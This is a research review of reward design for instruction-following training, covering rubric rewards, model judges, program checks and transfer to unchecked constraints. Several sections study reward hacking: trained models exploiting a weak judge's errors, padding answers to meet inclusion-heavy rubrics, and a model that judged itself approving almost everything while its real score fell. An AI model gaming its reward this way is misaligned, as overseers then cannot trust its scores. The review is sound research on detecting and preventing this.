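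This might not matter much for training, since Gunjal and colleagues got equally good results from human rubrics and from model-written ones based on reference answers. But a criterion can be missing from both kinds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from model-written rubrics by what they check. Criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to avoid something or to be correct had 8.6%. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

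Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can be false, bloated or beside the point. A model trained on a rubric that mostly lists what to include can raise its score by adding material, and little in the reward discourages it from adding too much.

### Satisfying the criteria without improving

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward answers during training and to score HealthBench afterwards. A model that learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would therefore also score higher on the benchmark. The GPQA-Diamond gains are more reliable because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, but they don't concern open-ended requests.

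Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. They checked the results with a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training.

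Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. The researchers then took the criteria for which the model had gained credit since the previous checkpoint and measured the share, by weight, on which all three panel members rejected the answer.

| Judge in training | Field | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
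|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, roughly two thirds of the model's apparent learning was false. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score improved until the end of the run.

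Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The first kind is partly the rubric writer's fault. A criterion such as "warns of losses and advises keeping some savings" would be easier to check if it were split in two.

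A more accurate judge doesn't help with what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the starting model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

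This is strong evidence that a rubric score can rise while answers get worse. But the panel is made up of language models, which may penalize long answers more than patients or doctors would. The researchers ran each configuration only once and haven't shown that changing the balance of criteria would fix the problem.

### Repairing rubrics

A developer can at least stop training in time, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. However, the panel used the same rubric, so the signal probably wouldn't detect harm that the rubric doesn't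 cover.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how they lead to reward hacking, and tests an automated method for detecting the hacking from the training answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores all the answers to a prompt on what remains. This makes the reward less predictable for an answer built from a fixed template that suits the full rubric. Every written criterion still counts over many steps, but dropout can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. In the 100-dollar example, it wouldn't discourage the lottery plan if nobody had written the criterion about gambling.

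Two papers from October 2026 try to improve the rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial methods to find and repair defects in the rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) drafts five rubrics for a task and compares how often answers from a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion. For example, a criterion requiring a warning about risk has an edge of 50 points if 90% of the stronger model's answers meet it and 40% of the weaker model's do. Rubricon picks the draft with the largest average edge, searches for missing criteria and removes any criteria that weak or evasive answers can satisfy. A large edge doesn't prove that a criterion is useful, because a criterion requiring five suggestions would also have an edge if stronger models write longer answers.

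Program checks can help with these repairs. For tasks that combine images and text, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, check each criterion with a program if possible and with a judge otherwise. For a program-checked criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and code compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, because it might copy it. Neither the extracting model nor the judge is given the image, because either might work out the right answer from it and credit the response with something it never stated.

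Yu and colleagues also give no reward to an answer that clearly fails any essential criterion. If the rule against gambling were essential, the lottery plan would earn 0 instead of 0.69. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks with their method than with RLVR, depending on the training data. Most of those benchmarks have definite answers, such as a number in a chart, so the gains are little evidence of how the method affects tone or judgment.

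Criteria can also come from experts without taking much of their time. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the user's intent and the important names. A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the reward combines the result with a score that a program calculates from the search results. Before training, the researchers checked that the rubric ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had. But they used the same set of rewrites they had drawn the rubric from, and a check before training can't show whether the model will learn to exploit loopholes in the rubric.

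## Transfer to constraints that training never checked

Suppose training teaches a model only to keep condolence notes under 80 words. The model might then also get better at writing a note in which no word appears twice, or at making a note warm. Either improvement would be transfer, but warmth is much further from what was trained because it has little to do with keeping track of words. Avoiding repeated words does require that, as the length limit does, and a program could have checked it.

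Experiments show clear transfer to new hard constraints, though the amount varies a lot with the training data. The evidence on soft constraints is weaker, mainly because the usual benchmarks mix both types in one score.

### New hard constraints

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had already been through SFT and DPO, and trained it with GRPO on constraint types from IFTrain and IFEval. As expected, its IFEval score rose, from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score also rose from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which has 58 constraint types that were not in the training data.

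(The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 82.4 to 92.2 and 28.9 to 45.9. The starting figures there belong to the finished Tulu 3 model, which had one more stage of training, and 45.9 appears elsewhere in the paper as the score of a trained Qwen model. The gain is large either way.)

The gain was uneven across the categories of IFBench that the researchers break out:

| IFBench category | Before | After |
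|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The model had never seen the test constraints, but it had practised related skills. The researchers split a single taxonomy of constraints into training and test types, and they designed IFTrain to teach some of the basic skills that IFBench tests. The transfer is still useful, but it is to constraints fairly similar to those used in training.

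In another experiment, transfer was incomplete even though the constraint types were the same in training and testing and only the numbers differed. For example, a limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. A developer who wants a model to respect short limits should therefore include them in the training data, which takes no extra work when the limit is a blank in a template.

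Pyatkin and colleagues also left whole categories of IFEval constraints out of training, one at a time. Leaving out length or keywords hurt the IFEval score most. The score stayed near 90 when they left out changes of case (such as all capitals) or detectable format. But the model was already best at those two categories before any of this training, scoring 94.2 on format and 82.9 on case, compared with 79.3 on keywords and 68.6 on length. The result therefore doesn't show that it learned case and format from the other categories.

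### What helps a model with unfamiliar constraints

The researchers trained on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of the IFEval types. IFEval scores were best with the full set. IFBench scores depended less on the number of IFEval types, but a larger and more varied set was still better.

Putting several constraints in one prompt also helped. IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, yet training with up to five or six gave better results on both than training with up to three. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, varied the share of each prompt's constraints used in training and saw a clear gain from the first quarter, then a slight decline as they added the rest. The difference may come from the reward, since Pyatkin and colleagues give partial credit, while Zeng and colleagues describe an all-or-nothing reward in their noise experiment.

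The training algorithm made a large difference on familiar constraints but only a small difference on unfamiliar ones. The table shows strict scores from a controlled comparison of DPO and GRPO, which used the same prompts and verification functions.

| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
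| Tulu 3 after SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but only 1 to 3 on IFBench. DPO trails partly because it needs a successful answer for each pair. The five models that supplied the answers succeeded mostly on easy prompts. Of the prompts they got fully right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. GRPO can also use the hard prompts, as long as some of the model's own answers do better than others.

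The last row also gives reason for caution about the main result. The same starting model, trained with GRPO in both cases, scored 30.6 here and 44.6 with the final recipe, yet the IFEval scores differ by less than three points. How well the training transfers evidently depends on details of the recipe that barely affect IFEval scores.

Reasoning before answering may help models follow constraints that training never checked. The researchers trained three base models with a prompt format that encourages them to reason first, and compared them with post-trained models from the same families, trained without that format. All three base models ended lower on IFEval but higher on IFBench. For instance, the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, while the Tulu 3 model, from the same base, scored 92.2 and 44.6. The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from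 that of the starting point, because both changed together. The base models had also learned little else. The Qwen one solved only 15.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school-level maths.

In one version of IFBench, the prompt contains a request, an answer, and then an instruction to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7 on these conversations after training only on ordinary single prompts, slightly more than the 68.6 it reached after training on conversations. Training on conversations alone transferred poorly to single prompts, where the model scored 34.7, up from 31.3 before training. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best IFBench results in both settings, with 54.8 on single prompts and 72.9 on conversations.

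### Where current models stand

When IFBench came out in 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%, and of the leading models only o3 clearly beat the small models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained. Those results are too old to show how well today's best models do. The scores that Zeng and colleagues published in January 2026 don't help much either, because they are for four open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. Those models scored between 20.7 and 33.7 before training.

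Another benchmark, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), gives a more recent picture of frontier models. Models write a document on a given topic. Most tasks provide an outline, and each constraint applies to one section, such as "this section should be in German". The "flat" tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document, as in IFEval and IFBench. Programs check some constraints, and a model judge, Gemma-4-31b, checks the others, which mostly concern content.

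| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

No model scored above 0.85 on either set of flat tasks, which suggests that models in 2026 still struggle with constraints on a whole response. The last column needs some caution, though, because GPT-5 nano, a small model that does badly on sections, ties with GPT-5.5 there and beats GPT-5.6 Sol. Either the larger models share some habit that lowers their scores on the flat tasks, or the flat scores measure something other than skill at following instructions. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators at an F1 of 0.73.

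### AutoIF's claim about soft constraints

Dong and colleagues claim that their training also helps with instructions that simple code can't check. Their evidence comes from FollowBench, which they chose for its open-ended instructions.

The table shows the results from 2024 after SFT and online DPO. IFEval scores are loose accuracy per constraint, and FollowBench scores are the average share of constraints met.

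| Student | Supervisor | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Itself | 86.9 → 88.0 | 62.9 → 67.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | Itself | 88.8 → 90.4 | 60.9 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | 53.4 → 57.9 | 52.3 → 56.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | 53.4 → 69.4 | 52.3 → 55.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-70B | 39.7 → 56.0 | 11.6 → 49.9 |

Every FollowBench score went up. The largest gain, 38 points, is mostly due to the model's low starting score. LLaMA3-8B was a base model that could barely hold a conversation, so almost any instruction data would have helped. Dong and colleagues also tuned it on ordinary ShareGPT conversations, which alone raised its score to 38.1. AutoIF's advantage over ShareGPT is about 12 points.

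Even those 12 points don't isolate the program checks. The ShareGPT answers came from ChatGPT and other chatbots, while LLaMA3-70B wrote the AutoIF answers, and AutoIF added preference training. A cleaner control would use the same queries and the same supervisor without any checkable constraints. (For Qwen2-7B, the ShareGPT comparison goes the other way. Tuning on ShareGPT lowered its score from 52.3 to 50.5, so AutoIF's advantage grows from 4.3 points to 6.1.)

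The two Qwen2-7B rows are a better test of the claim. GPT-4's data raised the IFEval score by 16.0 points, compared with 4.5 for Qwen2-72B's data, but it raised the FollowBench score by 3.4 points, compared with 4.3. If practice on checkable constraints were driving the FollowBench gains, the student that learned much more about those constraints should also have gained more on FollowBench.

The same pattern is clearer when the stages of training are compared. SFT passes on whatever the supervisor does well, including what no program checked, whereas preference training relies on the results of the programs' checks. With GPT-4's data, preference training on prepared pairs raised the IFEval score by 6.3 points and lowered the FollowBench score by 0.7, while the online version raised them by 6.8 and 0.6 respectively. With Qwen2-72B's data, the online version added only 2.5 points on IFEval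 but 3.3 on FollowBench. Some of these differences may be noise, but gains on IFEval don't appear to have a consistent effect on FollowBench scores.

The two large models are the strongest evidence for AutoIF. Each trained on data it had made itself, so it had no better model to imitate. Copied test questions probably don't explain their improvement on FollowBench either, since the researchers found less overlap with the benchmark in the AutoIF data than in ShareGPT. However, each model also filtered its own answers for relevance, which alone may have improved its score.

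### How much of FollowBench could be format?

FollowBench includes hard constraints, so a model could score higher on it without any transfer to soft ones. Jiang and colleagues sort its 820 instructions into six categories: 125 on content, 110 on situation, 150 on style, 150 on format, 200 on examples and 85 mixed. Their overall score averages the six category scores, so each category counts for a sixth, whatever its size.

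If Dong and colleagues averaged the scores in the same way, and only the format category improved, Qwen2-72B would need to gain about 28 points in that category to gain 4.6 overall. The mixed category also contains formats and required keywords. If both categories improved equally and the other four did not change, each would need to gain about 14 points.

Format constraints probably explain part of the 14-point gain on FollowBench, but not all of it. The gain seems too large for that, since the model gained only 1.1 points on IFEval, even allowing for how close it was to the top of that benchmark. This gives AutoIF's claim some support.

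The rest was not necessarily style or tone. The example category, for instance, puts misleading examples in the prompt and tests whether the model still follows the right pattern, so getting better at that would raise the score without making any answer warmer. Jiang and colleagues also found that most models already did well on style, which leaves less room to improve there than on examples or mixed constraints.

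Dong and colleagues report FollowBench by the number of constraints and not by category, so the 150 style instructions are buried in the average. What they do report is rather strange for LLaMA3-70B:

| Constraints in the instruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B before | 60.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B after | 71.0 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-72B before | 70.2 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
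| Qwen2-72B after | 76.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 |

Almost every model does worse as constraints are added, but before training LLaMA3-70B scored equally badly with one constraint and with five. Its average of 60.9 was also level with the 60.8 that Jiang and colleagues had reported for Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. Something other than the difficulty of the constraints, such as a formatting habit, may have lowered its scores. After training, its scores fall as constraints are added, and more than a third of the total gain is on instructions with a single constraint, so the training may simply have removed that habit. Qwen2-72B's results look normal both before and after training, so its 4.6-point gain is more trustworthy.

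All of this also depends on one kind of judge. GPT-4's verdicts on FollowBench agreed well with experts' verdicts, but the check covered only 100 answers from 2023 models, none of which had been trained on AutoIF's data. The judge's errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if training doesn't change how common they are. A model that learns to make its compliance conspicuous could pass more often without complying more often.

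### Later attempts to test the claim

Zeng and colleagues ran the closest replication. They trained four models with GRPO on hard constraints alone, using only rules to compute the reward. No model judge scored relevance, and the models wrote their own answers, so the reward did not depend on a stronger model. The table shows the share of instructions for which the models met every constraint before and after training.

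| Model | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.5 → 80.8 | 28.9 → 31.6 | 44 → 49 | 61.4 → 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.7 → 84.1 | 33.7 → 35.7 | 57 → 60 | 73.1 → 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 → 88.5 | 24.5 → 25.2 | 55 → 57 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 74.1 → 78.0 | 20.7 → 25.9 | 17 → 22 | 50.4 → 53.7 |

All eight changes on CFBench and FollowBench are improvements. The paper's introduction describes such results as success on "soft-only" benchmarks, but its results table labels both benchmarks as mixed, so better compliance with hard constraints could account for the gains.

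The IFBench gains are small, between 0.7 and 5.1 points. The smallest amounts to about two of the benchmark's 300 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct allows a direct comparison because Pyatkin and colleagues also trained it, raising its score from 31.3 to 45.9. They used 54 types of constraint and tens of thousands of prompts. Zeng and colleagues used roughly 4,900 prompts from Peng and colleagues' VerInstruct training set, whose hard constraints cover only length, format and keywords. The greater variety of constraints probably explains some of the difference, though the amount of data and the training settings also differed.

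The same model gained 7.6 points on FollowBench but only 2.7 on IFBench. If soft constraints are further from the training data than new hard ones, the gain on FollowBench should have been the smaller of the two. That it was larger suggests that much of it came from familiar constraints.

A model can fail a constraint by overlooking it or by being unable to meet it. Another possible reading, then, is that training on word limits may teach a model to take every stated constraint seriously, including "make it warm", without teaching it to solve the awkward word puzzles in IFBench. A model that can already write warmly would then improve more on soft constraints than on hard ones. This is the most plausible way for program checks to improve tone, but it would help only when the user asks for a tone the model has already mastered.

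Zeng and colleagues offer some evidence for a general skill of this sort. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. After training on hard constraints, the model put more weight on the user's query and less on the text of the constraints. They conclude that it had internalised instruction following and needed to attend less to the constraints. But the lower attention could equally mean that the model was neglecting the constraints, and attention weights are a poor guide to why a model behaves as it does. The conclusion also fits badly with Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that their own models tended to put the constraint ahead of the task after training.

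The most recent result is from October 2026, when Goldstein and colleagues reported that training on IFTrain barely improved performance on their document-writing benchmark and worsened it on AdvancedIF, the Meta benchmark with rubrics written by human experts. They were introducing a rival training set, LIFT-Train, produced by the same generator as their benchmark, so AdvancedIF is a fairer test because it was not made for either training set. Training on LIFT-Train, where most of the reward depends on what each section contains, didn't lower the AdvancedIF score.

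Training on AutoIF's data came with gains on a mixed benchmark, while training on IFTrain's came with losses on another. Differences in the models, judges and benchmarks could explain this, but so could the treatment of the user's request. AutoIF filters its answers for relevance, whereas IFTrain rewards only meeting the constraints, and many thousands of such rewards probably affect the rest of what a model writes.

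## Code, judge and combined rewards compared

Two teams trained models on the same 22,000 instructions and reached opposite conclusions. In 2025, Peng and colleagues concluded that rewarding a model only for meeting hard constraints works poorly and developers should combine program checks with a model judge. In January 2026, Zeng and colleagues concluded that training on hard constraints alone works better than training on a mixture of hard and soft ones, because the judge misses too many violations. If Zeng and colleagues are right, a developer could leave soft constraints out of training and still expect the model to get better at following them.

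### The shared dataset

Peng and colleagues built the dataset, VerInstruct, by working backwards from existing answers. They sampled 25,000 instructions with answers from four public datasets and had Llama3.1-70B-Instruct write constraints that each answer already met. For example, a plain question about solar panels with a playful answer becomes a request for a simple, friendly and imaginative explanation. A script added length limits based on each answer's length. They then dropped instructions with fewer than two constraints, which left about 22,000 with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

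This method avoids most impossible combinations, such as a news article in two words, because an answer that meets the constraints already exists.

Short programs check the length and keyword constraints, which make up 22.3% of the total. A judge checks the other 77.7%. Peng and colleagues call all of these soft, even the format constraints, which they found awkward to check in Python. In an average prompt, programs therefore check about 1.4 constraints and the judge checks about 4.8, some of which have little to do with meaning.

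The reward, called VerIF, is

r = (C + J) / 2

where C is 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint and J is 1 if the judge decides that it meets every soft one. Zeng and colleagues multiply the verdicts instead, so an answer earns 1 only if it meets every constraint of both kinds.

Suppose a model writes 16 condolence notes for a prompt that asks for warmth and fewer than 80 words. Four notes are short and warm, four short and cold, four long and warm, and four long and cold. With a perfect judge, GRPO would calculate these advantages:

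| Note | Code only | Judge only | Average of both | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and warm | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Short and cold | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Long and warm | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Long and cold | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Both combined rewards give the highest scores to notes that meet every requirement. The average also scores a half-right note above a useless one, while the product scores them the same.

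### What happened when Peng and colleagues removed the judge

Peng and colleagues trained Tulu 3 SFT with the full reward and with parts of it removed. QwQ-32B was the judge in training, and GPT-4o scored CFBench afterwards. The table shows strict scores per prompt on IFEval and scores on the third turn of Multi-IF's conversations. It also shows two sets of CFBench scores, because the figures changed between the June 2025 preprint and the version published that November.

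| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench, published | CFBench, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 32 | 63 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42 | 72 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41 | 70 |
| Judge for soft only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39 | 73 |
| Code for hard only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32 | 59 |

A code-only reward raised the IFEval score by 6.3 points but did not improve the CFBench score. In the preprint, it lowered the CFBench score by four points. Either result is evidence against automatic transfer from hard constraints to soft ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that the code-only reward did badly because most of the constraints in the data are soft, so it ignores most of the constraints in each prompt.

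The preprint and the published version both label the CFBench column as the share of instructions with every constraint met, but the preprint figures look more like the average share of constraints met. GPT-4o's score fell from 80 in the preprint to 67 in the published version. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable gap between the two measures for the similar GPT-4.1, which met 83% of the constraints but fully satisfied only 61% of the instructions.

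If that guess is right, both columns could be correct. Training with code alone would have left the number of fully satisfied instructions unchanged while lowering the share of constraints met, perhaps because gains on length came with losses on style. The guess would also explain why training with only the soft-constraint judge ranked first in the preprint and third in the published version. Most constraints are soft, so meeting more of them raises the average share the most, but an instruction is fully satisfied only if the hard ones are met too.

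(The revision also affects the comparison of small judges. In the published version, models trained with IF-Verifier-7B and with its untrained starting point both score 38 on CFBench, four points below the model trained with QwQ-32B. The preprint had them at 70 and 72, against 72 for QwQ-32B.)

Rewarding only the soft constraints raised the IFEval score more than rewarding only the hard ones, even though all of IFEval's constraints are hard. This is probably because the constraints sent to the judge included format constraints, and many of IFEval's constraints concern format.

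Using the judge for everything also worked surprisingly well. Scores were 2.8 points lower on IFEval and one point lower on CFBench than with the full reward, even though QwQ-32B had done badly on keywords and length in the pilot test. Its weak signal on length evidently still pushed training in the right direction.

### Can a judge replace the program?

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. It trained a model on instructions with constraints like those in IFEval, but withheld the programs' verdicts from the model. A language model turned each prompt into a checklist, a judge assessed each item separately, and the reward was the share of items met. This raised the IFEval score by up to 11.1 points. So exact checks aren't essential even for constraints that a program could check, though the quality of the judge and the checklist both affected the result.

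Dash and colleagues also work out when it's better to average separate verdicts than to use one verdict on the whole answer. Averaging reduces random error if the judge's mistakes on different items are largely independent. But if the goal is to meet every constraint, averaging gives partial credit to an answer that should get none.

Suppose an instruction has five constraints. When the judge assesses the whole answer at once, it accepts 70% of answers that violate at least one constraint. When it assesses each constraint separately, it accepts 95% of those the answer meets and 40% of those it violates. The correct reward for an answer with any violation is 0, so we can compare the two rewards by their average squared error.

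| Answer | One verdict on everything | Average of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Violates three constraints | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Violates one constraint | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Averaging is much better for bad answers and slightly worse for near misses. In this example, the average reward for a near miss is 0.84, which is close to full marks. As a model improves, more of its failures will be near misses, so averaging should help less as training continues. The example assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

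Another advantage of a program over a judge is that training can't change it. Dash and colleagues tried using one model as both writer and judge. By step 400, its IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, but its measured reward had risen because it was approving nearly everything. They reduced the problem by continuing to train the model's judgments on labelled examples and penalizing it for accepting too much.

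### Hard, soft and mixed training data

Zeng and colleagues trained four models on VerInstruct's hard constraints alone, on its soft constraints alone, and on the original mixture. Qwen3-32B judged whether responses met the soft constraints. CFBench and FollowBench scores are again the share of instructions with every constraint met, and the average also includes IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | Hard only | Soft only | Mixed |
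|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CFBench | 44 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| | FollowBench | 61.4 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| | Average of five | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | CFBench | 57 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| | FollowBench | 73.1 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| | Average of five | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | CFBench | 55 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| | FollowBench | 67.3 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
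| | Average of five | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | CFBench | 17 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| | FollowBench | 50.4 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| | Average of five | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

In the paper's table, hard-only training is ahead of mixed training on the five-benchmark average for two models and behind for the other two, never by more than 0.6 points. These results don't support the abstract's claim that hard-only training consistently outperforms mixed training. Elsewhere in the paper, Zeng and colleagues describe the two as on a par, which is more accurate.

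The table better supports the claim that hard-only data beats soft-only data. Hard-only training has the higher average for all four models, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. But three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, which favours hard-only training. Its lead is smaller on the other two. On CFBench, the lead is between zero and two points. On FollowBench, hard-only training leads by less than a point for three models and trails slightly for Llama.

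On CFBench, mixed data never scores lower than hard-only data, and it scores two points higher for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three points higher for Llama. On FollowBench, the two score within about 0.1 points of each other for every model. So on the benchmarks that include soft constraints, the main argument for leaving those constraints out of training is that it saves compute.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, a mixed reward matches or beats code alone on CFBench. They differ mainly on the effect of code alone, which raises CFBench scores by two to five points in Zeng and colleagues' experiments but does not raise them in Peng and colleagues'.

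### Why code alone worked in only one of the studies

The most likely reason is that the prompts differed, though neither paper tested this. Peng and colleagues switched off the judge but trained on the same prompts, so each prompt still contained an average of almost five constraints that had no effect on the reward. Zeng and colleagues describe their hard-only data as containing only hard constraints.

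Including a constraint in the prompt without rewarding it can do harm when it conflicts with a rewarded one. Suppose a group of condolence notes contains two short, warm notes, six short, cold ones, six long, warm ones and two long, cold ones. If the reward depends only on being short, every short note has an advantage of +1 and every long note −1. The average advantage is then −0.5 for a warm note and +0.5 for a cold one. If the prompt asks for warmth, this trains the model to ignore part of its instructions. If the prompt doesn't ask for warmth, the model may still learn to write colder notes, but it isn't trained to ignore a request.

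It's unclear how Zeng and colleagues obtained their hard-only prompts. They say that 22.3% of the instances in VerInstruct have hard constraints, but Peng and colleagues give 22.3% as the share of constraints that are hard. Each prompt has about six constraints, so very few prompts would happen to contain only hard ones. Zeng and colleagues probably deleted the soft constraints from mixed prompts, in which case their hard-only set could be much larger than the roughly 4,900 prompts their percentage implies.

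One could test the explanation by training the same model twice with the same code reward, once on the full VerInstruct prompts and once on those prompts with the soft constraints deleted, then comparing the two resulting models on soft constraints alone.

The starting models also differ. Tulu 3 SFT had only had supervised fine-tuning, so it may have had more to learn about soft constraints and less existing skill for code rewards to bring out. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was a finished chat model that already scored higher on CFBench. But a low starting score can't fully explain the difference, because Llama3.2-3B-Instruct started at 17 and still gained five points from hard constraints alone.

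The training judges can't explain the conflict, since neither code-only run used one. They help explain why Peng and colleagues got better results from the soft and mixed runs. QwQ-32B catches more violations than Qwen3-32B, and when Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the trained model lost 7.6 points on IFEval and 4 on CFBench. The rule for combining verdicts also matters only for the judge-based runs, because with code alone, both papers use a reward of 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise.

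The amount of training differed a lot. Peng and colleagues used 32 prompts per step and usually found their best checkpoint within 200 steps, or at most 6,400 prompts. Zeng and colleagues trained for 600 steps with a batch size of 128, which is 76,800 prompts if the batch size counts prompts. Longer training on hard constraints might eventually help with other constraints, but it also gives a model more time to find a judge's weaknesses, which could have held back the soft-only models in particular.

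Peng and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint by its IFEval score. For the code-only run, this selects the checkpoint that is best at hard constraints, regardless of how well it handles tone.

CFBench has 1,000 instructions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs, and both papers report only one score for each setting. Most gaps between hard-only, soft-only and mixed data in the Zeng table are two points or less and could be noise. The ten-point gap between code alone and the full reward in the Peng experiment is much harder to attribute to chance.

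The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 50 on CFBench in one paper and 44 in the other. On IFEval, which a program scores, its results in the two papers differ by only about a point. The judge or its prompt may account for much of the six-point difference on CFBench, which is larger than the gain Zeng and colleagues found from hard-only training. Comparing changes within each paper is therefore safer than comparing scores between them.

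### Attention as an explanation for transfer

Zeng and colleagues argue that hard-only training helps with soft constraints because it shifts the model's attention towards the user's query, which helps the model generalise. On IFEval, hard-only training increased average attention to the query by 0.38 and reduced attention to the constraints by 0.46. Soft-only training reduced attention to the query by 0.40 and increased attention to the constraints by 0.36. The trends were similar on CFBench.

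But the soft-only version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also improved, gaining 5.4 points on IFEval, 3 on CFBench and 7.3 on FollowBench. If both models can improve while their attention moves in opposite directions, a shift towards the query can't be necessary for improvement. It might still explain the small gap between the two models, but with only two to compare, any other difference between them would explain it equally well.

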